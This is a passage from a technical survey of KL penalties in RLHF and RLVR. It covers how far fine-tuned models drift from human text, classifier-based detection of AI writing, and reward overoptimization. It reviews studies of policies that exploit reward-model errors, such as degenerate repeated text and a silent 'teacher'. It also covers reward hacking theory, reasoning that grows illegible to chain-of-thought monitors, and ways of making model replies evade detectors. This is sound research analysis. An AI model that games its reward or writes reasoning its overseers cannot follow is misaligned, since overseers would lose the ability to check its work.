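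$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{people})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{P_{\text{people}}(y)}\right]$$

The penalty applies only to the first term. The second term is how much more likely the reference policy is than people to write a response, averaged over the policy's responses. It changes when the policy starts to favor different responses.

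In the three-response example at the start, the first term, which is the logged KL, was 0.008 nats and the second was 0.527. Before reinforcement learning, the first was zero and the second was 0.417. Training therefore moved the policy about 0.12 nats further from human text, although the logged KL rose by only 0.008. This will often happen early in training, because for small changes to the policy the logged KL grows with the square of the change, while the second term changes in direct proportion. The second term can also fall, and if it falls by more than the logged KL rises, the policy moves closer to human text.

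A more extreme case shows what discriminability adds and what it misses. Suppose one degenerate text, a single phrase repeated a hundred times, earns a high reward, and training has led the policy to produce it in half of its responses. Excluding that text, the policy's responses, the reference model's responses and human text all have the same distribution.

| Compared with | Probability of the degenerate text | KL from the policy | Best accuracy |
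|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 2.8 nats | 75% |
| People | 0.000000001 | 9.7 nats | 75% |

The policy's KL to the reference is 0.5 log(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.999), or 2.8 nats. Replacing the reference's probabilities with people's gives 9.7, so the term the penalty leaves out is 6.9 nats. The best classifier flags only the degenerate text. It catches half the policy's responses and almost never flags text from the reference or from people, so its accuracy is about 75 percent in both comparisons. That is enough to detect the problem, but it doesn't show that people are a million times less likely than the reference to write such a text. Collecting more human text would hardly help measure that difference, since even a million human texts would probably not contain one example.

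The difference affects how strongly the penalty deters degenerate text. The optimal policy writes the degenerate text half the time when that text's reward exceeds that of other responses by 6.9β, which is 0.28 points when β is 0.04. If the penalty could use people's probabilities instead, the required advantage would be 20.7β, or 0.83 points, but nobody can compute those probabilities.

The two measures are most useful together:

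| KL to the original reference | Accuracy against people | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High from the start | The reference already differed from people, perhaps because its SFT data came from other models |
| Low | Rising | The policy favors responses that the reference writes more often than people do |
| Rising | Flat | The classifier has saturated or can't see the change, or the change makes the policy no easier to tell from people |
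| Rising | Falling | The policy is moving toward human text |

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which analyzes rewards for agreeing with the most common answer among a model's own samples, shows one way the third row can arise. Because the KL penalty adds up over tokens, the way to raise such a reward with the smallest penalty is to change the few tokens of the final answer and leave the reasoning nearly untouched. A classifier that relies on style would probably not detect this change.

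### Why staying close to an imitator isn't enough

In the degenerate-text example, the reference policy imitated people very well. The KL from human text to the policy, which SFT minimizes, was only 0.001 nats, so further training on human text would have had little to correct. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that imitation almost unavoidably leaves openings like this.

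KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The KL from people to the reference and the KL from the policy to the reference can both be tiny while the KL from the policy to people is infinite. A single action is enough to cause this if people never choose it but the policy and the reference occasionally do.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones. One explanation is that the demonstrators behave normally until a certain event occurs, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. If the event has never happened, the data can't rule this out. Describing the switch takes some number of extra bits, Δ, so this explanation has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the normal one. A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore incurs a KL penalty of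 at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. More training data raises this penalty only indirectly, by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

Real language models are not such imitators, so they ran an experiment. Mixtral, an open base model, played a student, and a policy trained from the same model played the teacher. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation instead of a penalty. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, after which staying silent added very little. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations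 to the 10-nat policy's 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89 percent of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can turn something that happens once in 22,000 conversations into its normal behavior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy was probably more than 10 nats from human conversation, but this is a judgment, since they couldn't measure it. The experiment also covers just one task and one base model, and although silence was a simple strategy, it wasn't found by the kind of search the theorem describes. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can use a modest KL budget on one switch and then behave strangely for the rest of the conversation, so they recommend tracking total KL instead of KL per token. A classifier could easily detect a silent teacher.

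However, a limit on discriminability would be a worse safeguard than a limit on KL. Suppose developers required that no classifier be more than 52.5 percent accurate against human text, which caps TV at 0.05. The way to maximize reward under that cap is to move 5 percent of the probability onto the highest-scoring response, even if people never write it. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a TV limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the reference imitates people perfectly. A KL limit with such a reference would rule out anything people never do.

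The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible explanation of the demonstrators' behavior, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. A model that stays close to this imitator would, with high probability, stay at least as close to the demonstrators. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### The case for a stricter penalty

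Cohen and colleagues argue that the reference policy is the wrong anchor. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object to KL itself. A reward model learns from the reference policy's responses, so its errors are largest on responses that the reference policy rarely generates. How far those errors can mislead a new policy depends on the density ratio of the new policy to the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's responses. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, which greatly reduces the influence of large values. In the degenerate-text example, the KL was 2.8 nats, but the average density ratio was 250.

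A penalty based on the χ² divergence can be added to the KL penalty. This is equivalent to penalizing the ratio of a response's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original model, averaged over the fine-tuned model's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the KL penalty alone allows the optimal policy to make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. Adding the χ² penalty lowers that limit to about 11 times.

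Their illustration has four possible responses. The reference writes a decent one half the time, an excellent one and a worthless one once in 2n responses each, and another worthless one the rest of the time, where n is the number of preference pairs in the training data. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14 percent chance that the data contain neither rare response, and the reward model may then rate the rare worthless one as excellent. If it does, and β is 0.05, the KL-penalized policy writes that response 96 percent of the time, although the reference writes it once in 2,000 responses. The policy with the χ² penalty writes it about 0.5 percent of the time and nearly always writes the decent response.

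Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, makes a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO). They tested both on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, counting how often GPT-4o preferred the result to a baseline summary:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
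| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO is far more robust to long training and weak penalties, though its win rate still fell by 8.5 points at the higher β. These results cover one small model on one task. χPO also still measures distance from the reference policy, so if the reference produces something far more often than people do, the stricter penalty won't remove that excess.

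### Measuring drift from human language

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, deal with human text directly. They study the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which in some recent models has become hard for people to read. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, so illegible reasoning is a safety problem. They define language drift as

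$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{people}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where the distributions cover both the reasoning and the answer. This KL runs from people to the policy, the reverse of the penalty's direction. It is large when the policy no longer writes what people write, and it reacts weakly when the policy adds something new. In the degenerate-text example, language drift is only 0.69 nats, compared with 9.7 in the other direction.

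Their first theorem states that RLVR permits unlimited drift. The proof uses a policy that always gives the right answer but precedes it with the reasoning that people are least likely to write. Mixing more of this policy into the original model never lowers the reward, because the reward depends only on the answer, but drift grows without limit. The theorem doesn't show that RLVR tends to cause such drift, and it assumes a reward without a KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum of the penalized objective can have at most 1/β nats more drift than the reference policy. When β is 0.04, this limit is a loose 25 nats.

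The second theorem bounds how far SFT can make a policy drift from human text, provided that training never increases the policy's cross-entropy on the distribution of demonstrations and that the demonstrations cover everything people write. The first condition means the policy has to keep giving reasonable probability to everything in the demonstration distribution. The bound depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability among the demonstrations. If people write some text a million times more often than the demonstrations include it, the bound may be too high to be useful.

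Under the third and most pessimistic theorem, allowing more drift always makes a higher expected reward possible. Sullivan and Koller conclude that "constraining language drift necessarily constrains reward". The policy with the highest reward always gives the most likely correct answer, whereas people sometimes give other answers, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this policy into any other raises the other's reward. If the other policy was already the best one within the drift limit, the mixture must exceed the limit.

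This proof holds even if the language itself doesn't change. Suppose people get a problem right 90 percent of the time, and a policy writes exactly as they do except that it makes fewer mistakes. If it is wrong once in a thousand attempts, its drift is 0.37 nats. If it is wrong once in a million, its drift is 1.06 nats, and if it is never wrong, its drift is infinite. The policy can therefore gain nearly all the available reward with very little drift, and readers would have no trouble following its reasoning. A similar problem arises with Christiano's block-stacking robot, since imitating people exactly includes imitating their failures.

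Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a practical level of reward requires. They argue that a model that gives a correct answer after humanlike but mistaken reasoning would still have drifted, because the words would no longer mean what they used to. That argument is stronger for problems people can't solve than for those they usually can.

### The legibility experiment

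Since nobody can compute the human distribution, the experiments used legibility as a proxy. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, using either SFT or the DAPO version of RLVR, with five random seeds for each combination. They cut off each model's reasoning at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then read each fragment, without the question, and guessed the answer the original model would give. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, whether or not it solved the problem.

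The legibility gap in the table is the area under the curve of RLVR legibility minus SFT legibility, so negative values mean that RLVR reasoning was harder to follow than SFT reasoning. The matched comparison uses checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| Model | RLVR accuracy | SFT accuracy | Legibility gap, best checkpoints | Legibility gap, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
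| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

RLVR made reasoning less legible in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Qwen already being able to solve many of the problems. In 41 percent of cases its first answer was right, but it then went on generating new questions, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behavior, and Sullivan and Koller suggest that new language came with it. When the readers were other runs of the same model, RLVR reasoning was again less legible than SFT reasoning for Llama and Gemma, but more legible for Qwen. The Llama and Gemma results suggest that each run drifted in its own direction.

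Legibility is only loosely related to the KL in the theorems. A neat bulleted list can be perfectly legible without resembling human writing, and an expert's private notes can be illegible even though a human wrote them. A reader's success also depends on when the answer first appears. If one model gives its final answer two thirds of the way through and another gives it in the last line, the first will seem more legible even if both write like people. The readers were also fine-tuned. They are unlikely to have drifted identically, but similar training data could have given them some of the same habits.

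The explanation based on new tasks relies on comparing one model with two others, but the models differ in more than their initial ability. Sullivan and Koller point out that they used only small models and one dataset, and that no experiment tested the third theorem. A C2ST could address part of this. GSM8K includes written solutions, so a tester could train classifiers to separate them from each model's reasoning on held-out questions. SFT would have an advantage because its demonstrations came from the same source. The test would therefore also need human solutions from elsewhere.

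### Does reinforcement learning prefer small changes?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) seems at first to contradict Sullivan and Koller. It reports that reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the original model than SFT does, even without a KL penalty. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, reinforcement learning preserved far more of its earlier abilities than SFT did at the same performance on the new task.

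Their explanation is that reinforcement learning samples responses from the model and reweights them, so it builds on responses the model already gives, while SFT pulls the model toward whatever the demonstrations contain. For rewards of 0 or 1, they proved under simplifying conditions that reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the smallest KL to the starting model among those that always succeed. Real neural networks don't meet those conditions exactly.

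They also found that the KL from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. The R² was 0.71 for the language models; the 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from a small image classifier. In the image experiment, TV predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of 0.80. Since the accuracy of a two-sample test's classifier is tied to TV, it would probably be a weaker guide to forgetting than KL, which developers can compute anyway.

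One paper measures distance from the starting model and the other from human text. SFT on human solutions can increase the first distance while reducing the second. The papers also make different kinds of claim, since Sullivan and Koller's first theorem describes the worst case that RLVR permits, while Shenfeld and colleagues describe what RLVR usually does.

The size of the smallest possible change helps reconcile them. If the original model solves a problem with probability p, the nearest policy that always solves it has a KL of log(1/p) to the original. That is 0.9 nats when p is 40 percent, 3.9 nats at 2 percent and 9.2 nats at 0.01 percent. Even a method that makes the smallest possible change must therefore move far from the original model on hard problems, which fits the difference between Qwen and the other two models. But if the model's rare successes happen to contain odd wording,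 the nearest successful policy will produce it too, and neither the reward nor the KL to the reference measures whether people would write that way.

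## What has been measured on base and fine-tuned models

Several studies comparing base and fine-tuned language models have found that fine-tuning usually makes a model's text easier to tell from human text, although the size of the effect depends heavily on the classifier. The studies mostly tested released models, so their results reflect the combined effect of all of a model's fine-tuning. They also covered finished text, not the reasoning traces that Sullivan and Koller examined.

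### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six genres, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. Each model continued the first passage, and the researchers compared its continuation with the second. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. All six gave a usable continuation for 8,290 of the texts. The classifiers used 66 of Biber's linguistic features, and the researchers checked the results on a second corpus of 9,615 texts.

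In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) also had base and fine-tuned models continue the same openings of human-written texts, in five domains including news and college essays. They kept only continuations whose length was within 20 percent of the human continuation's. They then counted how often existing detectors flagged the text as AI-written, rather than training a classifier.

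In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) studied one-sentence replies that nine open models wrote to social media posts. They trained BERT, a text encoder similar to RoBERTa, to separate each model's replies from an equal number of human ones, and averaged three runs. Each model wrote about 5,000 replies for X, 9,840 for Reddit and 1,180 for Bluesky.

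In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) built a classifier called DivEye. It uses nine statistics on how predictable a text's tokens are to the small model GPT-2, including how sharply predictability changes from one token to the next. They tested it on eight variants of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from each training stage.

| Study | Measure | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
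|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues | Accuracy of logistic regression | About 75% | Roughly 93–98% |
| Anand and colleagues | Share flagged by the detector Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| Anand and colleagues | Share flagged by the detector GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |
| Pagan and colleagues | Accuracy of BERT | At least 85% | Higher |
| Basani and Chen | Accuracy of DivEye | 97.3% | Up to 100% |

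All of these comparisons agree in direction, but the DivEye result is weak evidence. Basani and Chen used 600 texts and held out a quarter. If that means 600 per variant, the base model's 97.3 percent corresponds to 4 errors in 150. The difference between four errors and none has a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. They also trained one detector on all the variants, most of which were fine-tuned, so its training data contained fewer examples of base-model text than of fine-tuned text.

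Of the detectors Anand and colleagues used, only Fast-DetectGPT did not flag fine-tuned text more often than base text, but it also had a high false alarm rate on human text.

Prompting is a possible confound in these comparisons, because a base model continues a text by default while an instruction-tuned model has to be told to. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, the instruction-tuned Llama models sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text", and the smaller base model once repeated the name Deborah 308 times in a single document. The opening phrase would barely affect grammatical features, but a transformer fine-tuned as a classifier could rely on it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. Its base models need three example answers in the prompt and may copy their formatting, so the study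 runs them with and without lists and bold text in the examples.

### How close base models are to people

Base models write almost like people, judging by the detectors Pangram and GPTZero. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports the same pattern. It also reports that further training on base-style text was enough to make a fine-tuned model's writing look human to detectors again, without any attempt to evade them.

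However, classifiers trained on base-model text can usually recognize it, as the BERT and DivEye results show. Commercial detectors probably do worse because they have learned the style of AI assistants, which base models lack. Before testing, Anand and colleagues removed degenerate base-model outputs, such as repetitive ones, which excluded one of the ways base models differ from people.

The detector results are more informative about the distance between base and fine-tuned text. Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of one and 9.2 percent of the other, so the total variation distance between them is at least 0.89, and the best possible classifier could tell them apart at least 94.6 percent of the time.

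The estimated effect of fine-tuning also depends on which type of classifier is trained. Logistic regression was about 75 percent accurate on Reinhart and colleagues' base models. On the same texts, random forests, which can also use combinations of features, were typically 93 to 98 percent accurate across the six models, even when they trained on one corpus and classified the other. Fine-tuning therefore seems to add a great deal of drift when measured with logistic regression and much less when measured with random forests. Both classifiers were less accurate on base models than on fine-tuned ones, so the finding that fine-tuning increases drift is more reliable than the estimates of how much.

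Anand and colleagues also measured closeness to human text without a detector. For each word in a text, they found the longest passage starting there that also occurs in a large collection of public text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. Human text scored highest in all five domains, followed by base models and then fine-tuned ones. The human texts may have scored well partly because some came from sources in the collection. A base model could also score well by repeating its training data, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model writes like people.

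### The style that fine-tuning adds

Instruction-tuned models tend to write dense prose with many nouns. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as people, and nouns formed from other words, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its outputs. The base Llama models used most of the measured features at close to human rates, and larger models did not write more like people than smaller ones.

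*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* found the same two grammatical habits in seven other instruction-tuned models, except in stories by the Qwen models. Its prompts only described the text to write, so the habits don't depend on asking a model to continue someone else's passage.

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns using a detailed hand-built grammar of English instead of Biber's features. They compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions that models wrote from the headline and first three words. They tested six base models from 2023 and six newer instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer models used more participial clauses and more nouns with modifiers than the journalists did, and fewer names and reporting verbs such as "said".

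The researchers also measured diversity with the Shannon index, which is higher when a text uses more kinds of construction and uses them more evenly. People used the most diverse sentence structures, and the newer models used less diverse ones than the older models did. For word types, which the grammar defines by how a word can combine with others, the 2023 models were more diverse than people and the newer models were less diverse. Diversity is therefore a poor substitute for distance from human text, because a model's text can be either more or less diverse than people's.

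Sentence length shows how easily a classifier could pick up the change:

| Source | Average tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Newer models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |

Short sentences made up only 1 percent of GPT-4o's output. A rule that labels short sentences "human" and all others "model" would correctly label about 65 percent of single sentences from GPT-4o and the 2025 journalists. For the base models, the best rule based on the same cutoff would correctly label at most 53 percent.

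Instruction tuning may not be the only cause. The two groups differ in model family, size and training data, and the newer models received a different prompt, which asked for a paragraph and gave two or three sentences as an example length. That request could encourage longer sentences. Human news writing barely changed between the two periods, so changes in journalism can't explain the difference.

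### Reward models as detectors

If fine-tuning trains models to write text that a reward model scores highly, the reward model's scores should help distinguish that text from human writing. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested this with a public reward model of 500 million parameters that had not been trained as a detector. It usually gave GPT-4's stories higher scores than human-written ones, with an AUROC of 0.928.

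This fits the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, where the reward determines how much more likely a response becomes. But the formula compares a policy with its own reference policy, using the reward the policy was trained on. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people, using someone else's reward model, so the formula didn't guarantee that the scores would separate the two.

The effect was also weaker on other kinds of text. The AUROC averaged 0.79 across stories, news and biomedical answers, which means it averaged only about 0.72 on the last two. Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training may focus more on common kinds of text than on expert writing.

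Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model to prefer ChatGPT's answers to human ones, which raised the average to 0.979. This result is weaker evidence about reward, because the model could have learned ChatGPT's style. The trained reward model also detected text from an OLMo model that had gone through SFT but no preference training, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.99. They think that SFT implicitly teaches human preferences, but the SFT data could also have contained ChatGPT-like writing.

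### Results that depend on the kind of text

Which model seems most human depends on the kind of text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* measured the distance between samples of human and model text using MMD on 67 of Biber's features. For each of five registers, it compared 600 human texts from before ChatGPT with 600 from each model, all about 400 tokens long. Every model was further from the human sample than two human samples normally are from each other. The Qwen models were closest to the human texts in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B was closest in research papers and how-to articles. Rewording the conversation prompts changed the distances but not the models' ranking.

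The size of the gap varied too. Logistic regression separated human from model text with 98.8 percent accuracy in conversation and 92.0 percent in how-to articles. Model texts varied less than human texts in four registers, but more in conversation. Pagan and colleagues likewise found replies on X harder to detect than those on Reddit or Bluesky. Using the same detector, Xu and Zubiaga found that text was easier to detect after RLHF on one task but harder on another. This may be another example of this variation, although the topics of their samples didn't match.

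A test that uses only one kind of prompt could therefore rank two checkpoints in the wrong order for the kind of text users request most.

### Making replies harder to detect

Pagan and colleagues also tried to make the models' replies more human. Including ten of a user's earlier replies in the prompt lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts by that user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points. A description of the user's interests and style made almost no difference. Supervised fine-tuning on human replies often made instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made some base models easier to detect.

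With the best setup, BERT's accuracy was between 75 and 85 percent for most base models. It usually fell by another 5 to 10 points when the researchers generated 20 candidates per reply and used a random forest to choose the most human-looking one. This extra step may be why the paper's introduction gives a range of 70 to 80 percent after calibration.

The replies that looked most human were less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. The table gives the median cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two replies, where 1 is the maximum:

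| Platform | Original setup | Most human-looking of 20 | Most similar of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching a person's meaning are competing goals. Selecting for each goal separately led to the same candidate 5 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. This suggests that the goals are nearly unrelated, but not that they strongly conflict. Two people answering the same post would also say different things, so the scores for matching meaning are hard to interpret without knowing how similar human replies are to each other.

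BERT's accuracy is harder to interpret because the human texts in its training and test data were a random sample of human replies, not replies to the posts the models had answered. The comparison is fair if both sets of replies cover similar users and subjects. But on X, the models imitated only users with at least 20 replies in the test data, while the human sample could include anyone. Comparing those users' replies with the random sample would show how much this difference matters. BERT also had no matched pairs from which to learn whether a reply suits its post, so it could classify an irrelevant reply as human.

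### Models released in 2026

Text from recent models is still easy to recognize. El Attar and colleagues' linguistic features distinguished GPT-5.6-sol's text from human text. Nakajima and Mizuno trained separate detectors for each model version, and these caught nearly all the abstracts that version had rewritten, even for the newest versions.

Current language models can also recognize AI text without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested such models on 1,000 news articles published after all the models had been released. The models' classifications matched those of Pangram 4.1 for 93 to 98 percent of the articles. Since Pangram supplied the labels, these figures measure agreement and would not reveal mistakes that Pangram and the models shared. On 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4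 percent lower than on all the fiction, so the models were probably not just recalling texts from their training data.

This ability is new. In a 2024 experiment cited in *Represented but misread* (2026), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than chance at identifying the speakers in Turing-test conversations. According to the paper, such judges also tend to favor one answer, and the favored answer varies between model generations. Anyone who uses a language model to track drift should therefore use the same version throughout.

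None of these results shows how much fine-tuning contributed, because measuring that requires a base version for comparison. Reinhart and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's base version, and outside researchers have the same problem with other closed models.

### Why the accuracies don't share a scale

A model whose text is classified with 97 percent accuracy has not necessarily drifted further from human text than one with 80 percent, because accuracy also depends on text length. Pagan and colleagues classified single sentences, while Reinhart and colleagues classified passages of about 500 words, or roughly 25 sentences. If each sentence added independent, normally distributed evidence, 75 percent accuracy on one sentence would become 99.96 percent on 25, and 95 percent accuracy on 25 sentences would require only 63 percent on each. Real sentences aren't independent, but the social media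 replies could still differ more from human text per word than the long passages do.

Prompts can affect detection just as much. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), fine-tuned detectors were 99.9 percent accurate on news text by Llama 3.3 70B when its prompt contained no examples. With three examples in the prompt, accuracy was 79 percent, even though the detectors had trained on the same kind of text. Adding the examples made almost no difference on scientific abstracts.

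Pooling different kinds of text also lowers accuracy. In the five-register comparison, a separate classifier for each register was 92 to 99 percent accurate, but a single classifier for all registers was 88 percent accurate. A feature that suggests a model wrote a conversation may be normal in a research paper, so one set of weights can't suit both.

Saturation makes even gains in accuracy hard to compare between studies. A classifier that starts at 97 percent can gain at most 3 points, however far the model drifts. To find out whether a new model has drifted more than Llama 3 did, a tester would have to evaluate both models and their base versions with the same prompts, human corpus and classifier.

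## Judging whether drift is overoptimization

High discriminability alone doesn't show overoptimization, because text can differ from human text without being worse. Drift may still be a warning sign, because reward models tend to be less accurate on responses unlike those they were trained on. A policy that has drifted away from those responses should therefore be at greater risk of exploiting the reward model's errors.

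### Why distance might track risk

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much less reliable a reward model is on responses unlike its training data. They collected the responses that a policy wrote during RLHF and called a response "supported" if every token in it could have come next in the reward model's training data. They paired each response with the initial model's answer to the same prompt, then checked whether the proxy reward model and a stronger gold model preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9 percent of pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data. They agreed on only 58.1 percent of pairs with unsupported responses, where random guessing would give 50 percent. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

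Even unlimited training data from the same distribution would not solve the problem. As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, when a reward model can't be right everywhere, training gives it the best fit to the responses in its data, which usually come from the SFT model. Once the policy has moved away from the SFT model, a different fit would be better. They therefore retrain the reward model at intervals, weighting each training pair by the density ratio of the current policy to the SFT model. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 percent.

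The reweighting may account for little of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues raised the density ratios to the power 0.001, which turns even a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. In a separate comparison with one seed, ordinary training reached 59.6 percent and the full method reached 71.7 percent. Keeping the old reward model and changing only the KL penalty's reference to a more recent policy gave 67.5 percent, which is most of the gain.

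In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on a fixed reward model's error that rises in proportion to the shift in the policy's distribution. Because this is only an upper bound, the error can grow with drift but does not necessarily do so.

The argument also concerns a policy's distance from the reward model's training responses, which language models usually wrote, rather than its distance from human text. Suppose an SFT model answers half of all prompts with bulleted lists, and the reward model is trained on its answers. A classifier can easily tell the lists from human text, but the reward model has been trained on thousands of them. A tester who wants to know whether a policy's responses are too unlike that training data for the reward model to judge them well should therefore train a second classifier, with the reward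 model's training responses in place of the human corpus. If those responses all came from the reference policy, the logged KL already measures this distance. If they came from several models whose probabilities the developers don't have, a classifier may be the only practical way to estimate it.

### A guarantee that depends on distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned the argument into a theorem. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy pushes the true reward below the base policy's. This is a stricter standard than overoptimization, because a policy whose true reward has peaked and started to fall may still be better than the base policy.

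Let r be the correlation between the two rewards, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Here χ² is the average density ratio of the new policy to the base policy, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has gained at least 0.375. If χ² is 9, the true reward could have fallen by 0.375 with the same proxy gain.

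This guarantee needs an upper limit on χ², but classifier accuracy can't provide one for either χ² or KL. In the degenerate-text example, χ² was about 249 even though the best accuracy was only 75 percent.

Laidlaw and colleagues did use a discriminator, but they took the density ratio from its log-odds. They mainly studied control problems, where a policy takes many actions in sequence and a small change at each step can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the difference between actions does not capture this. They therefore trained a discriminator to separate the distributions of situations that the two policies reach, known as their *occupancy measures*, and penalized the policy for reaching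 situations that the base policy rarely reaches.

The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, for the best version and strength of each penalty:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
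| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions |

These results are good evidence that a discriminator can estimate a distance worth controlling, but weaker evidence that this works for text. In RLHF a whole response counts as one action, so the two kinds of penalty coincide, and Laidlaw and colleagues computed the penalty from the models' probabilities without a discriminator. They expect the two penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Their penalty also measures distance from a base policy, which in RLHF is the SFT model rather than a sample of human text.

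### A discriminator in the reward

The experiments closest to the question are those of Damani and colleagues, who combined a verifiable reward with a discriminator in a method they call VARL. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf 1\{y\text{ passes the check}\}\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

D is the discriminator's probability that the response is a demonstration, and φ is a feature map that selects what the discriminator receives. With ρ for the demonstrations' distribution over features and π for the policy's, an ideal discriminator gives D = ρ/(ρ + π). A feature that the policy produces as often as the demonstrations do earns 0.5, and one that it produces nine times as often earns 0.1. A failed check earns nothing, however human the response looks. For policy responses that pass, the average of D is

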